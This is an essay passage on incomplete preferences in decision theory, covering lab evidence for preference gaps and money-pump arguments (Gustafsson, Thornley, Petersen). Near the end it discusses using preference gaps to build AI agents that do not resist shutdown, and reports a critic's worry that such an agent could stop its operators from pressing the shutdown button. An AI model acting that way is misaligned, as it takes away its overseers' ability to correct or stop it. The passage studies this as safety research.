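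The test assumes that if she prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, then she prefers A to C. People seem to violate this when differences are too small to notice. Someone may not be able to taste the difference between 100 and 101 grains of sugar in her coffee, or between 101 and 102, though she can easily taste the difference between 100 and 200. If indifference includes cases like these, it is "thick", and a small improvement to one option may not be enough to make her prefer it. The traveller clearly notices $500 when she compares Lisbon with and without it, because everything else is the same. She might overlook the money when she compares two cities that differ in a hundred ways. This explanation is less plausible for a larger sum, and researchers can also test whether people show the same pattern in simpler comparisons.

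The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a more general criterion in 2006. In their model, an agent counts an option as choosable if she prefers nothing else on the menu to it, so several options may be choosable at once. If two options are both choosable when she faces only those two, she is either indifferent between them or has a gap in her preferences. Her choices from other menus show which. If she is indifferent, either option can replace the other on any menu without changing the result. The traveller does not count Lisbon as choosable when the alternative is Lisbon plus $500, but she does count Kyoto as choosable against that same alternative. Lisbon and Kyoto are therefore not interchangeable, so she has a gap.

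To apply this criterion, we must know everything she would find choosable, which we cannot learn from a single pick. Michael Mandler's approach works with picks. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) explain in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, he distinguishes an agent's choices from her tastes. She always picks something, so her choices are complete, though they may be intransitive. Her tastes are transitive but may be incomplete. Intransitive choices can therefore reveal a gap in her tastes.

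Suppose the traveller picks Lisbon over Kyoto, and Kyoto over Lisbon plus $500. If each pick showed that she ranked the chosen option at least as high, she would have to rank Lisbon at least as high as Lisbon plus $500, which she does not. So at least one of her picks did not express even a weak preference. (A person who picks like this may also lose money over a series of trades.)

Mandler's criterion can give both false positives and false negatives. Someone whose tastes change between two picks could choose intransitively without ever having a gap in her preferences. And someone with many gaps may never choose intransitively, because she always settles those cases by the same rule, such as going to the city with the warmer winter. Her choices would then look like those of someone with a complete ranking.

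### Hidden preferences and vague ones

One can accept everything the traveller says and still deny that she has a gap in her preferences. Perhaps she ranks Kyoto slightly above Lisbon plus $500 but cannot tell that she does. Similarly, someone looking at two distant towers may be unable to tell which is taller, even after a builder adds a brick to one of them. This doesn't show that the towers' heights can't be compared.

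The traveller may not know what rents are like in Kyoto. According to the standard theory, this does not excuse her from ranking Kyoto, because she should rank the options using her credences about rents, just as she would rank a gamble. The reply therefore works only if she does not know her own attitude.

People sometimes discover a preference they already had. If the traveller felt a pang of disappointment when the Kyoto ticket went to someone else, she might realise that she had wanted it. But the towers have heights that make one taller than the other, whether or not anyone measures them. It is less clear what would make it true that the traveller secretly prefers Kyoto if her feelings are mixed, her picks vary, and careful reflection leads her sometimes to one city and sometimes to the other. Cailloux and Destercke define preference as an intuitive attraction that stays the same over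 a reasonable time and when irrelevant features of the context change. On this definition, a preference that never shows up as a stable attraction does not exist. A defender of the complete-in-advance view can reject the definition, but must then explain what the hidden preference consists in.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a preference she doesn't know about or has no preference at all. *Constructive Decision Theory* represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and suggests that the set may express her lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. That lack of confidence could fit either case.

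Another reply is that the comparison is vague. There may be no exact sum at which the traveller starts to prefer Lisbon, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. John Broome's 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* argues that such vagueness leaves no room for firm gaps. His argument concerns comparisons such as "better than", but one can apply it to preference.

Suppose that for some range of sums, it is plainly false that the traveller prefers Lisbon with the money, and plainly false that she prefers Kyoto. This range is unlikely to have a sharp upper edge, with $7,999 inside it and $8,000 outside. So near the top there must be some sum at which it is still false that she prefers Kyoto, but neither true nor false that she prefers Lisbon. Broome thinks there can be no such sum. In his view, if it is false that Y beats X, and not false that X beats Y, then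 X has the advantage and so beats Y. That would make it true that she prefers Lisbon at that sum. Broome concludes that a range of firm gaps would need sharp edges. Since he finds sharp edges implausible, he thinks the whole range is vague.

Broome supports his principle by imagining that he must give a prize to the better of two candidates. If it is false that the first is better, but not false that the second is, the prize should go to the second. This seems right as advice about the prize. But to conclude that the second candidate really is better, we have to infer a ranking from what someone should do when she must choose, which is very close to the step that failed in the forced-choice argument.

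Even if Broome is right, that gives little support to the complete-in-advance view. On one common account of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the words precise. Each way of making the traveller's preferences precise gives a complete ranking, so it is true that she prefers one city, prefers the other, or is indifferent. But none of these three attitudes is definitely hers, and no number is definitely her utility for Kyoto. Her preferences can be completed in several ways, which is more or less what the extendability view already allows.

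### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

The forced-choice argument implies that anyone who can choose has complete preferences, so evidence of gaps in ordinary people's preferences counts against it. Such evidence would count less directly against someone who merely says that preferences ought to be complete. Gaps are hard to detect because experimenters normally learn about preferences by making people choose. To find one, they have to offer something else, such as a delay, a coin toss or the answer "I don't know".

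In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice at a small cost. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, participants could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and get a small bonus, or choose between them a week later without the bonus. If the cash is €5 and the bonus is 10 cents, someone who prefers the cash should commit to it and receive €5.10. Someone who is indifferent should also commit, because either option with the bonus is better than either without. So the design includes a small-improvement test, and only someone with a gap in their preferences seems to have a reason to wait. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

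However, people may pay for flexibility without having a gap in their preferences. Someone might rank the cash above the lottery today but expect to feel more adventurous next week, or to know more about her finances by then. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the conclusion depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility. The design can also miss gaps, since a person who cannot compare the options may see no reason to expect to do better in a week.

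Cettolin and Riedl used a coin toss instead. They offered 55 participants at Maastricht University €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns, each holding 100 red or black balls. The mixture was unknown in one urn and known in the other, where it changed over 21 decisions from all red to all black in steps of five balls. In each decision, participants could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked for them.

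This is a small-improvement test repeated many times. If someone betting on red ranks the unknown urn exactly level with a known urn containing 40 red balls, she should prefer the known urn when it contains 45. So someone who assigns the unknown urn an exact value should use the random device at most once. Cettolin and Riedl excluded participants who had made plainly inferior choices in the first or last decision, which left 35. Of these, 23 per cent never used the device, 29 per cent used it once, and 48 per cent used it at least twice, mostly in consecutive decisions.

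To check whether this was only thick indifference or carelessness, the experimenters replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50 for a new group of 50. Of those they analysed, 90 per cent used the device at most once. This makes the sugar-grain explanation unlikely, because people who overlook a difference of five balls should have done so here too. For another group, the experimenters raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. Around 60 per cent of participants used the device repeatedly, and they tended to do so when the known urn offered better odds than before, as expected if they had a range of credences about the unknown urn. However, the samples were small, and the participants were literally reporting indifference.

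A participant may also choose the coin toss because she prefers a mixture of known and unknown risks to either urn alone, just as an investor may prefer a mixed portfolio to either of two shares. She could then choose the toss many times even if her preferences were complete. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to separate these explanations. Among the roughly half of participants whose preferences had looked incomplete, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. The behaviour of about a quarter of all participants therefore points specifically to gaps.

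Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that Cettolin and Riedl tested whether participants would pay a small amount for a coin toss, and took a consistent refusal as a sign of a gap in their preferences. Danan and Ziegelmeyer instead took willingness to pay for a delay as a sign of a gap. These readings are compatible, because a delay gives someone another chance to form a preference and a coin toss does not. But someone with a gap might also pay for a coin toss to avoid making the decision. Each reading depends on a theory of what people do when they can't compare two options.

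In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) distinguish indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences as sources of deliberate randomising. They designed a mechanism to identify choices that fit broad classes of complete preferences. They found that choices that conflict with expected utility theory often also conflict with more flexible theories that assume complete preferences.

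### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti let participants say directly that they could not rank two options. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles, such as one paying $14 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know". To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told them that a procedure would estimate their preferences from their answers and use the estimate to choose a gamble for them. The procedure would ignore answers of "I don't know".

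Of the participants, 39 per cent said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked the two gambles. Those who did gave this answer for an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, so gaps appeared in about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie, since when the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. They also don't seem to have used the answer to save effort, since they took slightly longer over it than over a definite ranking. In a separate treatment with 200 people, where some payoffs were hidden or given by awkward formulas, 76 per cent gave the answer at least once.

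Of the participants who were certain of their estimate of how often the word of the day is a verb, 36 per cent still reported a gap in their ranking of the gambles, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not certain. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants exact probabilities, 37 per cent reported a gap. They conclude that most of these gaps come from unsettled attitudes to risk, and so concern utilities more than credences. Cettolin and Riedl's participants, in contrast, rarely showed signs of a gap when they knew the odds. The two results do not directly conflict, because Cettolin and Riedl's test, using a random device twice in 21 decisions, is stricter than Nielsen and Rigotti's, saying "I don't know" once in 50.

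The same participants also had to choose between all the gambles without the option of saying they did not know. In 14 per cent of the cases where they had stated a definite preference, they now chose the other gamble. If every such reversal counts as a sign of incomplete preferences, 98 per cent of participants had them. Nielsen and Rigotti favour this reading because the comparisons in which many people reversed themselves were also those in which others most often said they did not know (a correlation of about 0.8).

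But people also make mistakes. When one gamble paid more whatever the word was, participants ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time. If people err this often on the easiest questions, a reversal rate of 14 per cent could arise without many hidden gaps. The correlation suggests gaps but does not establish them, since people are also more likely to slip when two gambles are close in value. The figure of 39 per cent is better evidence for gaps, although it includes only those that people noticed and were willing to report.

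### When people may put off choosing

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they showed participants 26 menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had put off choosing from that menu paid £1 in one experiment and 50 pence in the other.

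The analysis covered 282 people. About 35 per cent of those who could defer did so at least once, and on average they deferred at nearly half the menus. Of those who had to choose every time, 57 per cent made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer. Some of this difference is automatic, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer opportunities to contradict herself. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the difference fell from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a related experiment with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the groups.

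The results were clearer when participants were grouped by their answers to a personality questionnaire. When they had to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70 per cent of the most decisive third. When they could defer, 78 per cent of the indecisive group and 72 per cent of the decisive group were consistent. One would expect this if indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and fill them erratically when forced to choose.

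People may put off a choice for other reasons. In one experiment, participants could try out the headsets before deciding, so they might have deferred to learn more. But people deferred about as often in the other experiment, where they could learn nothing new. They may also have deferred to avoid effort. Deferring at a particular menu cost 50 pence only if the computer drew that menu and the participant won, so the average cost was about half a penny. At that price, even someone who could rank all the headsets by thinking hard might sensibly wait to see which menu mattered. But if effort were the main reason, we would expect people to defer more often at larger menus, and they did not.

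Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared two models of the people who deferred. In the first, a person has a complete ranking and always chooses the best option. In the second, a person has an incomplete but transitive ranking and chooses only when she prefers one option to everything else on the menu. The second model fitted 81 per cent of them better than the first did, and fitted 30 per cent perfectly. Schelling's behaviour in the bookshop also follows from the second model.

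Among participants who had to choose every time, the odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, although they were learning nothing new about the headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call this introspective learning, a term that suggests the participants were discovering preferences they already had. But they may instead have been forming preferences and then sticking to them, which would produce the same rise in consistency.

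## Whether preference gaps can be exploited over a sequence of choices

The traveller may pick Kyoto over Lisbon plus $500 one day and Lisbon over Kyoto the next. If someone arranges these offers in the right order, she will lose money. A money pump is a sequence of offers in which an agent makes only choices her preferences allow, yet ends up with something worse than she could have kept. If gaps in an agent's preferences exposed her to a money pump, defenders of completeness could point to an actual loss instead of relying on intuitions about what rationality requires.

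Johan Gustafsson (2022) begins *Money-Pump Arguments* with a money pump for cyclic preferences. A newly hired professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, because of how he weighs salary against prestige. The dean lets him swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and charges him $20 each time. The professor ends up with his original contract and $60 less. If he had known the whole plan, he could have stopped early. Losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational, so Gustafsson requires the victim of a convincing pump to know all the offers in advance. He constructs a more elaborate pump that exploits an agent with cyclic preferences even under this condition.

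### A loss in two swaps

Suppose the traveller has a ticket to Lisbon and $500. A dealer tells her that he will offer her a ticket to Kyoto in exchange for both. If she accepts, he will then offer her a ticket to Lisbon, without the $500, in exchange for the Kyoto ticket.

| Kyoto for Lisbon plus $500? | Lisbon for Kyoto? | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (no offer) | Lisbon plus $500 |
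| Accept | Refuse | Kyoto |
| Accept | Accept | Lisbon |

Her preferences allow her to trade Lisbon plus $500 for Kyoto, and then Kyoto for plain Lisbon, because in neither trade does she prefer what she gives up to what she gets. If she makes both trades, she loses $500 she could have kept by refusing the first, and she knew this from the start. Someone indifferent between Kyoto and Lisbon plus $500 would avoid this loss, because she would prefer Kyoto to plain Lisbon and refuse the second trade.

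The professor must make each trade to follow his preferences, whereas the traveller could refuse either offer without acting against hers. The dealer also takes a risk, since she may stop at Kyoto, and then he has only exchanged one ticket for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and concedes that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. Because the traveller's preferences don't require her to trade, her loss might also come from how she picks when she has no preference, rather than from the gap itself.

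### From a permitted loss to a compelled one

Gustafsson therefore tries to show that gaps can compel a loss. He starts from four premises about the two swaps:

- **Exploitation:** Making both swaps, while knowing what is on offer, violates a requirement of rationality.
- **Decomposition:** If a sequence of choices violates such a requirement, and nothing is wrong with the agent's preferences or credences, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
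- **Separability:** Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on what she did before or gave up.
- **Independence of the future:** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what she expects to choose.

Suppose that nothing is wrong with the traveller's preferences and she makes both swaps. By exploitation and decomposition, at least one swap is irrational. By separability, the second swap, Kyoto for Lisbon, isn't irrational, because she has no preference between them and can no longer get the $500. So the first swap, Lisbon plus $500 for Kyoto, is irrational. This holds even if she then keeps Kyoto, because her actual later choice makes no difference to whether that swap is rational.

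So far, the traveller only has a reason to be cautious. If she refuses Kyoto, she keeps her $500 and her preference gap does her no harm. But Gustafsson then designs a longer money pump that exploits this caution. The traveller again has Lisbon plus $500. The dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | What she gets in exchange for Lisbon plus $500 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon plus $400 |
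| 2 | Lisbon plus $300 |
| 3 | Kyoto |
| 4 | Kyoto, at a cost of $100 |

If she refuses all four, she keeps what she has. We can work out what she should do by starting from offer 4. Her gap is wide enough that she has no preference between Lisbon plus $500 and Kyoto at a cost of $100, so she might accept offer 4. If she is cautious, she should take Kyoto at offer 3, because refusing could leave her with Kyoto at a cost of $100 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Kyoto.

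At offer 2, she can expect to get Kyoto if she refuses. She has no preference between Kyoto and Lisbon plus $300, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with Lisbon plus $300, which is worse than Lisbon plus $400, or with Kyoto, which she doesn't prefer to Lisbon plus $400. Being cautious, she accepts offer 1. She pays $100 for nothing, although she could have kept the money by refusing four times.

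Gustafsson adds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality. Whether the traveller is rational should not depend on which dealers she happens to meet. He concludes that rationality requires completeness. He then uses completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, so if this argument fails, those arguments lack support for one of their premises.

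The argument depends heavily on separability. The traveller pays the $100 because she can't rule out choosing Kyoto at a cost of $100 after refusing Kyoto for free. If her earlier refusal could affect which choices are rational for her, she might be able to rule that out.

The intermediate conclusion that she should refuse Kyoto in the two-swap case also seems odd. Suppose she knows that she always keeps the last ticket she took, so she is certain she will go to Kyoto if she accepts it. Gustafsson says that accepting would still be irrational, because his premises make no assumption about her credences. This is hard to believe, since she has nothing against Kyoto and is certain she will get it. If she then surprised herself by taking plain Lisbon, we might blame that second choice, which would mean rejecting separability. Or we might say that her prediction was reasonable but wrong, which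 would mean rejecting the premise that making both swaps is always irrational.

### A rule about options already turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks an agent with preference gaps can avoid all such losses if she never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 online essay, he explains that she can make a plan and use it to decide between options when she has no preference.

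In the two-swap case, the traveller may accept or refuse Kyoto. If she accepts, she has turned down Lisbon plus $500. Plain Lisbon is worse than that, so the rule requires her to refuse the second swap and keep Kyoto. She ends up with either Lisbon plus $500 or Kyoto, so she cannot lose the $500 without getting something in return.

The rule also changes what happens in the four-offer case. By offer 4, she has turned down Kyoto, so she can't choose Kyoto at a cost of $100 and will keep Lisbon plus $500. At offer 3, she may therefore take Kyoto or refuse it. At offer 2, she has already turned down Lisbon plus $400, so she can't accept Lisbon plus $300. She can work out at offer 1 that refusing will lead to Kyoto or Lisbon plus $500. Neither is worse than Lisbon plus $400, and Lisbon plus $500 is better, so even a cautious traveller should refuse.

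Agents also need to avoid missing out on gains. Suppose the traveller starts with plain Lisbon, and the dealer will offer to swap it for Kyoto, and then to swap Kyoto for Lisbon plus $500. If she only swaps for something she prefers, she will refuse Kyoto and never get the $500. Thornley's full version, the Caprice Rule, also covers this case. She can foresee that Lisbon plus $500 is available, so she doesn't settle for plain Lisbon. She accepts Kyoto, and can then keep it or swap it for Lisbon plus $500.

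Thornley points out that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference. Suppose she has given up X, which she prefers to Y, and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule requires her to choose Z. This would go against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z, but then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z. She would have given up X for a choice between two worse options, which she would not have done if she knew the offers and thought ahead. The argument therefore depends on her strict preferences being transitive, and on her knowing what she will be offered and foreseeing her own choices.

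*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves more general results about a similar rule for whole plans. At each point, the agent may follow any acceptable plan unless it was worse than another acceptable plan when she could have chosen either. Petersen shows that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even when chance events affect what they can get. Their preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as some complete and transitive ranking respects them all. It matters that the rule takes the past into account, because Petersen also shows that agents can miss out if they only work backwards from the end of the decision problem and consider each way of resolving a gap.

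Considering whole plans also avoids a problem with the simpler rule. Suppose the traveller gives up Lisbon plus $500 for Kyoto, and then the Kyoto programme closes, leaving her to choose between Lisbon without the $500 and a year at home. Both are worse than what she turned down, so the simpler rule forbids both. But she may have planned from the start to go to Kyoto if possible and to Lisbon otherwise. If the programme was unlikely to close, she may well have had no preference between this plan and keeping Lisbon plus $500. In that case, she can go to Lisbon without breaking Petersen's rule.

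Gustafsson considers a rule of this kind, "the Conservative Approach", on which an agent follows a plan as long as she doesn't prefer to deviate from it. He accepts that the rule would block his argument for completeness if rational agents had to follow it, but he doubts that they do. Once the traveller has Kyoto, she can no longer get Lisbon plus $500, so giving it up is a sunk cost. That doesn't seem to be a reason for her to refuse plain Lisbon, which she likes no less than Kyoto.

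But the usual objection to caring about sunk costs is that it leads people to choose things they like less, such as sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. The traveller never does this, because she considers what she gave up only when her preferences don't settle the choice. Considering it then keeps her from losing $500.

It is less clear whether the traveller would be irrational to break the rule. If an employee may take Monday or Tuesday off, but not both, and she takes Monday, then taking Tuesday as well is wrong only because of what she did on Monday. A defender of separability could reply that her employer's rule is about the whole week, while rationality is about doing as well as possible from now on. But the traveller does equally well from now on, by her own standards, whether she keeps Kyoto or takes Lisbon, so it is hard to see why rationality should forbid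 her to let her past choices decide between them. And if rationality permits her to follow the rule and she knows that she will, her preference gap does not force her to lose anything.

### Does following the rule fill the gap?

One could object that the traveller has now acquired the missing preference. After giving up Lisbon plus $500, she reliably keeps Kyoto when the dealer offers her plain Lisbon, just as she would if she preferred Kyoto. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader suggests that an agent who follows the Caprice Rule completes her preferences lazily, adding a new one each time she chooses between options she had no preference between.

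This is partly true. The traveller originally had no preference between Kyoto and Lisbon when Lisbon came with anything from a cost of nearly $6,000 to a bonus of nearly $8,000. Once she has given up Lisbon plus $500, the rule stops her from swapping Kyoto for Lisbon with any smaller bonus. She may still accept or refuse a swap for Lisbon with a bonus between $500 and $8,000. If we treat her reliable choices as preferences, her gap has shrunk from $14,000 to $7,500.

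There is also a reason not to call them preferences. The traveller keeps Kyoto because of what she gave up for it. If she later had a new choice between Kyoto and Lisbon for another year, she might choose either. Thornley adds that someone who preferred Kyoto would pay at least a little to make getting it more likely. But the traveller may refuse to pay anything to raise her chance of Kyoto from 50 to 60 per cent when the alternative is Lisbon. She may also refuse when the alternative is Lisbon plus $500. No one with complete preferences would refuse in both cases, since she can't be indifferent in both.

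Petersen calls the same worry "trammelling", and distinguishes between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what she actually does. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule stands between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay. This doesn't show that it preferred hay all along, since it could have walked the other way. When an agent knows which choices she may face, her rule selects a plan at the start, and following that plan doesn't change her preferences. If options she has never considered keep turning up, her past choices may restrict her later ones. But Petersen proves that she will always keep preference gaps between some options, however many choices she makes.

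Even if the traveller did acquire a preference, the as-needed view allows agents to form preferences when they make decisions. A stronger objection, from Gustafsson, is that if someone has to change her preferences to avoid a loss, something was wrong with the old ones, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." This is convincing when someone has to give up a preference, as the professor does. But the traveller only adds a preference where her earlier ones left the matter open, and she could have added the opposite one by keeping Lisbon plus $500.

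### Flipping a coin and keeping to the result

In a forum exchange about the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, someone asked how one would exploit an agent who has no preference between two options until she has to choose. She then flips a coin, prefers whichever option it selects, and keeps that preference from then on. An exploiter has to make her an offer before she has the preference he wants to exploit.

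Suppose she starts with Lisbon plus $500 and the dealer offers her Kyoto. If the coin lands heads, she keeps what she has. If it lands tails, she takes Kyoto and now prefers it to Lisbon plus $500. Since she also prefers Lisbon plus $500 to plain Lisbon, she can infer that she prefers Kyoto to plain Lisbon. When the dealer offers her plain Lisbon, she refuses without flipping again. She ends up with Lisbon plus $500 half the time and Kyoto the other half.

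This works only if she draws inferences from her earlier results. If she only remembered them, she would treat Kyoto and plain Lisbon as a new pair and flip again. She would then lose $500 whenever both coins landed tails, a quarter of the time.

An agent who forgets each result also loses $500 a quarter of the time if the dealer makes each offer once, but she can lose much more if he repeats the offers she refuses, because she flips again each time. On average, he needs two attempts to get her to accept Kyoto and two more for plain Lisbon. He can then start again, offering Kyoto for Lisbon and charging her $500 to switch back. After twelve rounds, or about 48 offers, she will have lost $6,000. He can continue at this price only until Lisbon costs so much that she prefers Kyoto, though he could take more by raising the price of Kyoto as well. An agent who remembers her results and draws inferences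 from them can't lose money in this way.

If the forgetful agent knew about the two swaps in advance, she could protect herself by refusing Kyoto, because she can't count on keeping it. But she would then pay $100 in the four-offer case. Gustafsson's argument is therefore strongest against an agent whose past choices have no effect on her later ones. Under Separability, a rational agent with a good memory should, in effect, choose as if she were this agent.

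Memory does not always protect the coin-flipper. If she starts with plain Lisbon and flips a coin when the dealer offers her Kyoto, she will keep Lisbon half the time and miss the later offer of Lisbon plus $500. To avoid this, she must think ahead and flip only between Kyoto and Lisbon plus $500.

Gustafsson would deny that someone has a gap between two options merely because she hasn't compared them yet. Like the defender of completeness who compared having preferences to being able to add, he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options in a certain way if one compared them. But the coin-flipper isn't disposed to rank either Kyoto or Lisbon above the other, because the result depends on a coin she hasn't flipped. She isn't disposed to leave them unranked either, since she will rank them as soon as she has to choose. Before the flip, she has no preference and is not indifferent,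 so she violates completeness. However, Gustafsson's pump exploits gaps that would survive a comparison, and she doesn't fit his description of someone with such a gap.

### Committing in advance

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a different argument for filling gaps early, which is that an agent with gaps can often do better by committing in advance to how she will fill them. The paper treats such an agent as a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking, who swap one option for another only if they all agree.

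In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two. As a pair, they therefore have the same pattern of preferences as the traveller. Pepperoni corresponds to Lisbon plus $500, mushroom to Lisbon, and anchovy to Kyoto.

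Suppose John and David have a 50 per cent chance of getting a mushroom pizza that they can swap for anchovy, and a 50 per cent chance of getting an anchovy pizza that they can swap for pepperoni. If each can veto any swap, John will block the first and David will block the second, so they will end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, they will get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both gain, because anchovy is as likely as before and pepperoni has replaced mushroom. If the two chances were unequal, they could keep the probability of anchovy the same by agreeing to accept one of the swaps only some of the time.

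By agreeing to this, they have in effect ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which leaves no gaps among the three. The traveller could gain in the same way by deciding in advance to swap Lisbon for Kyoto and then Kyoto for Lisbon plus $500.

This is a good argument against refusing every swap that one doesn't positively prefer. But Thornley points out in the discussion of the essay that an agent with preference gaps can choose in other ways. If she follows the Caprice Rule and knows what may happen, she will reject the plan that leaves her with mushroom, because another plan is better. She gets the same benefit without completing her preferences.

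Thornley thinks the traveller has no reason to change her preferences if she doesn't know about the later offer. If she keeps Lisbon without knowing that Kyoto would have led to Lisbon plus $500, he thinks she is like someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Wentworth replies that people often think ahead without knowing which trades will be available. When he and David are offered anchovy for mushroom, they may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. He suspects that the Caprice Rule looks good only because small decision trees leave out this kind of uncertainty.

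Thornley answers that the traveller can treat uncertain offers as gambles. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that accepting Kyoto will lead to an offer of Lisbon plus $500, which she would take. Accepting Kyoto then gives her equal chances of Kyoto and Lisbon plus $500. She should accept if she prefers this gamble to plain Lisbon, but if she has no preference, she does nothing wrong by keeping Lisbon. Another reader objects that accepting could leave her $500 better off than keeping Lisbon and could never leave her worse off. Thornley replies that she could end up with Kyoto, which she does not consider at least as good as Lisbon because she cannot compare the two. He adds that a general rule of preferring any gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out worse would lead to cyclic preferences.

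Committing in advance may also do nothing to prevent missed gains. Suppose the traveller will have to choose between Lisbon and Kyoto without being able to think ahead. There is a 50 per cent chance that choosing Kyoto would lead to an offer of Lisbon plus $500, and a 50 per cent chance that choosing Lisbon would lead to an offer of Kyoto plus $500. If she chooses Lisbon with probability p, her chance of missing out on a better version of what she chose is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so committing to either city wouldn't reduce it.

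If the chances were 60 and 40 per cent instead, she could reduce the risk to 40 per cent by always choosing Kyoto. But this would also change her chances of ending up in each city, and she has no view on whether that would be an improvement. To reduce the risk further, she would have to think ahead, and then she could use the Caprice Rule. Thornley notes that people with complete preferences can also gain from commitments. If someone expects to meet many vegetarians who would trade for a mushroom pizza, it may be worth committing to trade something she likes better for mushroom. This suggests that Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more about the value of commitments than about preference gaps.

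Wentworth observes that in Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping the gaps in her preferences and filling them. This seems right, but it shows only that she may fill them early, not that she must. If she expects to learn more about the cities or her own tastes, she also has a reason to wait.

### Requirements and predictions

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley is mainly interested in the prediction that advanced artificial agents will come to act as expected utility maximisers because they will recognise this as the only way to avoid foreseeable losses. To undermine that prediction, he only needs to show that such agents could avoid those losses another way. He does not need to show that breaking his rule would be irrational. His reply could therefore succeed against the prediction even if Gustafsson were right about separability.

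Thornley cares about the prediction because he hopes designers can use preference gaps to make artificial agents that don't resist shutdown. For this purpose, an agent's actual behavior matters more than what its preferences permitted at the outset. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic worries that an agent with a preference gap between having its shutdown button pressed and not having it pressed might pick one outcome and then stop its operators from changing it. Petersen's distinction between permitted and actual choices answers the charge that someone who follows one permitted plan must have preferred it to the others, but it does not by itself remove the critic's worry.

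### Offers that nobody can make

A reply to *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* suggests that gaps matter only for choices that someone could bring about. It describes a hypothetical Dr Malicious who looks for situations where people lack well-ordered preferences, pushes them into those situations and takes their money. Nobody can push us into a world where the only food is peach ice cream, and anyone who could would have easier ways to get rich. So it doesn't matter if we can't compare that world with one where Shakespeare never existed. According to the reply, looking for inconsistent preferences is rarely worth the effort in everyday life, but people do lose money because of them on Wall Street and in Las Vegas.

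This is reasonable as practical advice, though another participant in the exchange notes that we can't tell in advance which problems we will face. But it doesn't answer Gustafsson, who thinks that the mere possibility of a forced loss shows that someone's preferences are defective, just as a bridge that would collapse under a lorry is badly built even if no lorry ever crosses it. If his argument fails, it must be for some other reason, such as separability being false.

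Another argument in the reply is that people always do something when they face a choice, and that what they do will be exploitable unless it implies an ordering. Thornley's rule is a counterexample, since the traveller can follow it without ranking Kyoto against Lisbon and still avoid the loss. She also doesn't need to know in advance which offers Dr Malicious can make. As long as she can foresee the rest of his offers once he starts, she can wait until then to apply the rule.

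Gustafsson's argument requires the pump to be possible, and he acknowledges that some outcomes may be unable to occur in the required order. He deals with some of these cases by treating two outcomes as the same unless it is rational to care about the difference between them. But this would not allow a dealer to offer John an act that turns his sixth egg into a good omelet if and only if it is rotten. Even if money pumps established completeness for everything people could swap, they would not establish it for all the acts Savage requires an agent to rank.

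## Filling gaps one at a time without becoming inconsistent

An agent who settles a comparison by flipping a coin and sticks to the result is safe from money pumps only if she works out what her earlier results imply. With two cities and $500, that takes one step. Once the options include gambles, her preferences can imply an answer to a question she has never considered, and a new preference can be compatible with each of her old ones but not with all of them together. On the extendability view, she may add any preference as long as her preferences, taken together, still have a completion.

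### Consistency without a full ranking

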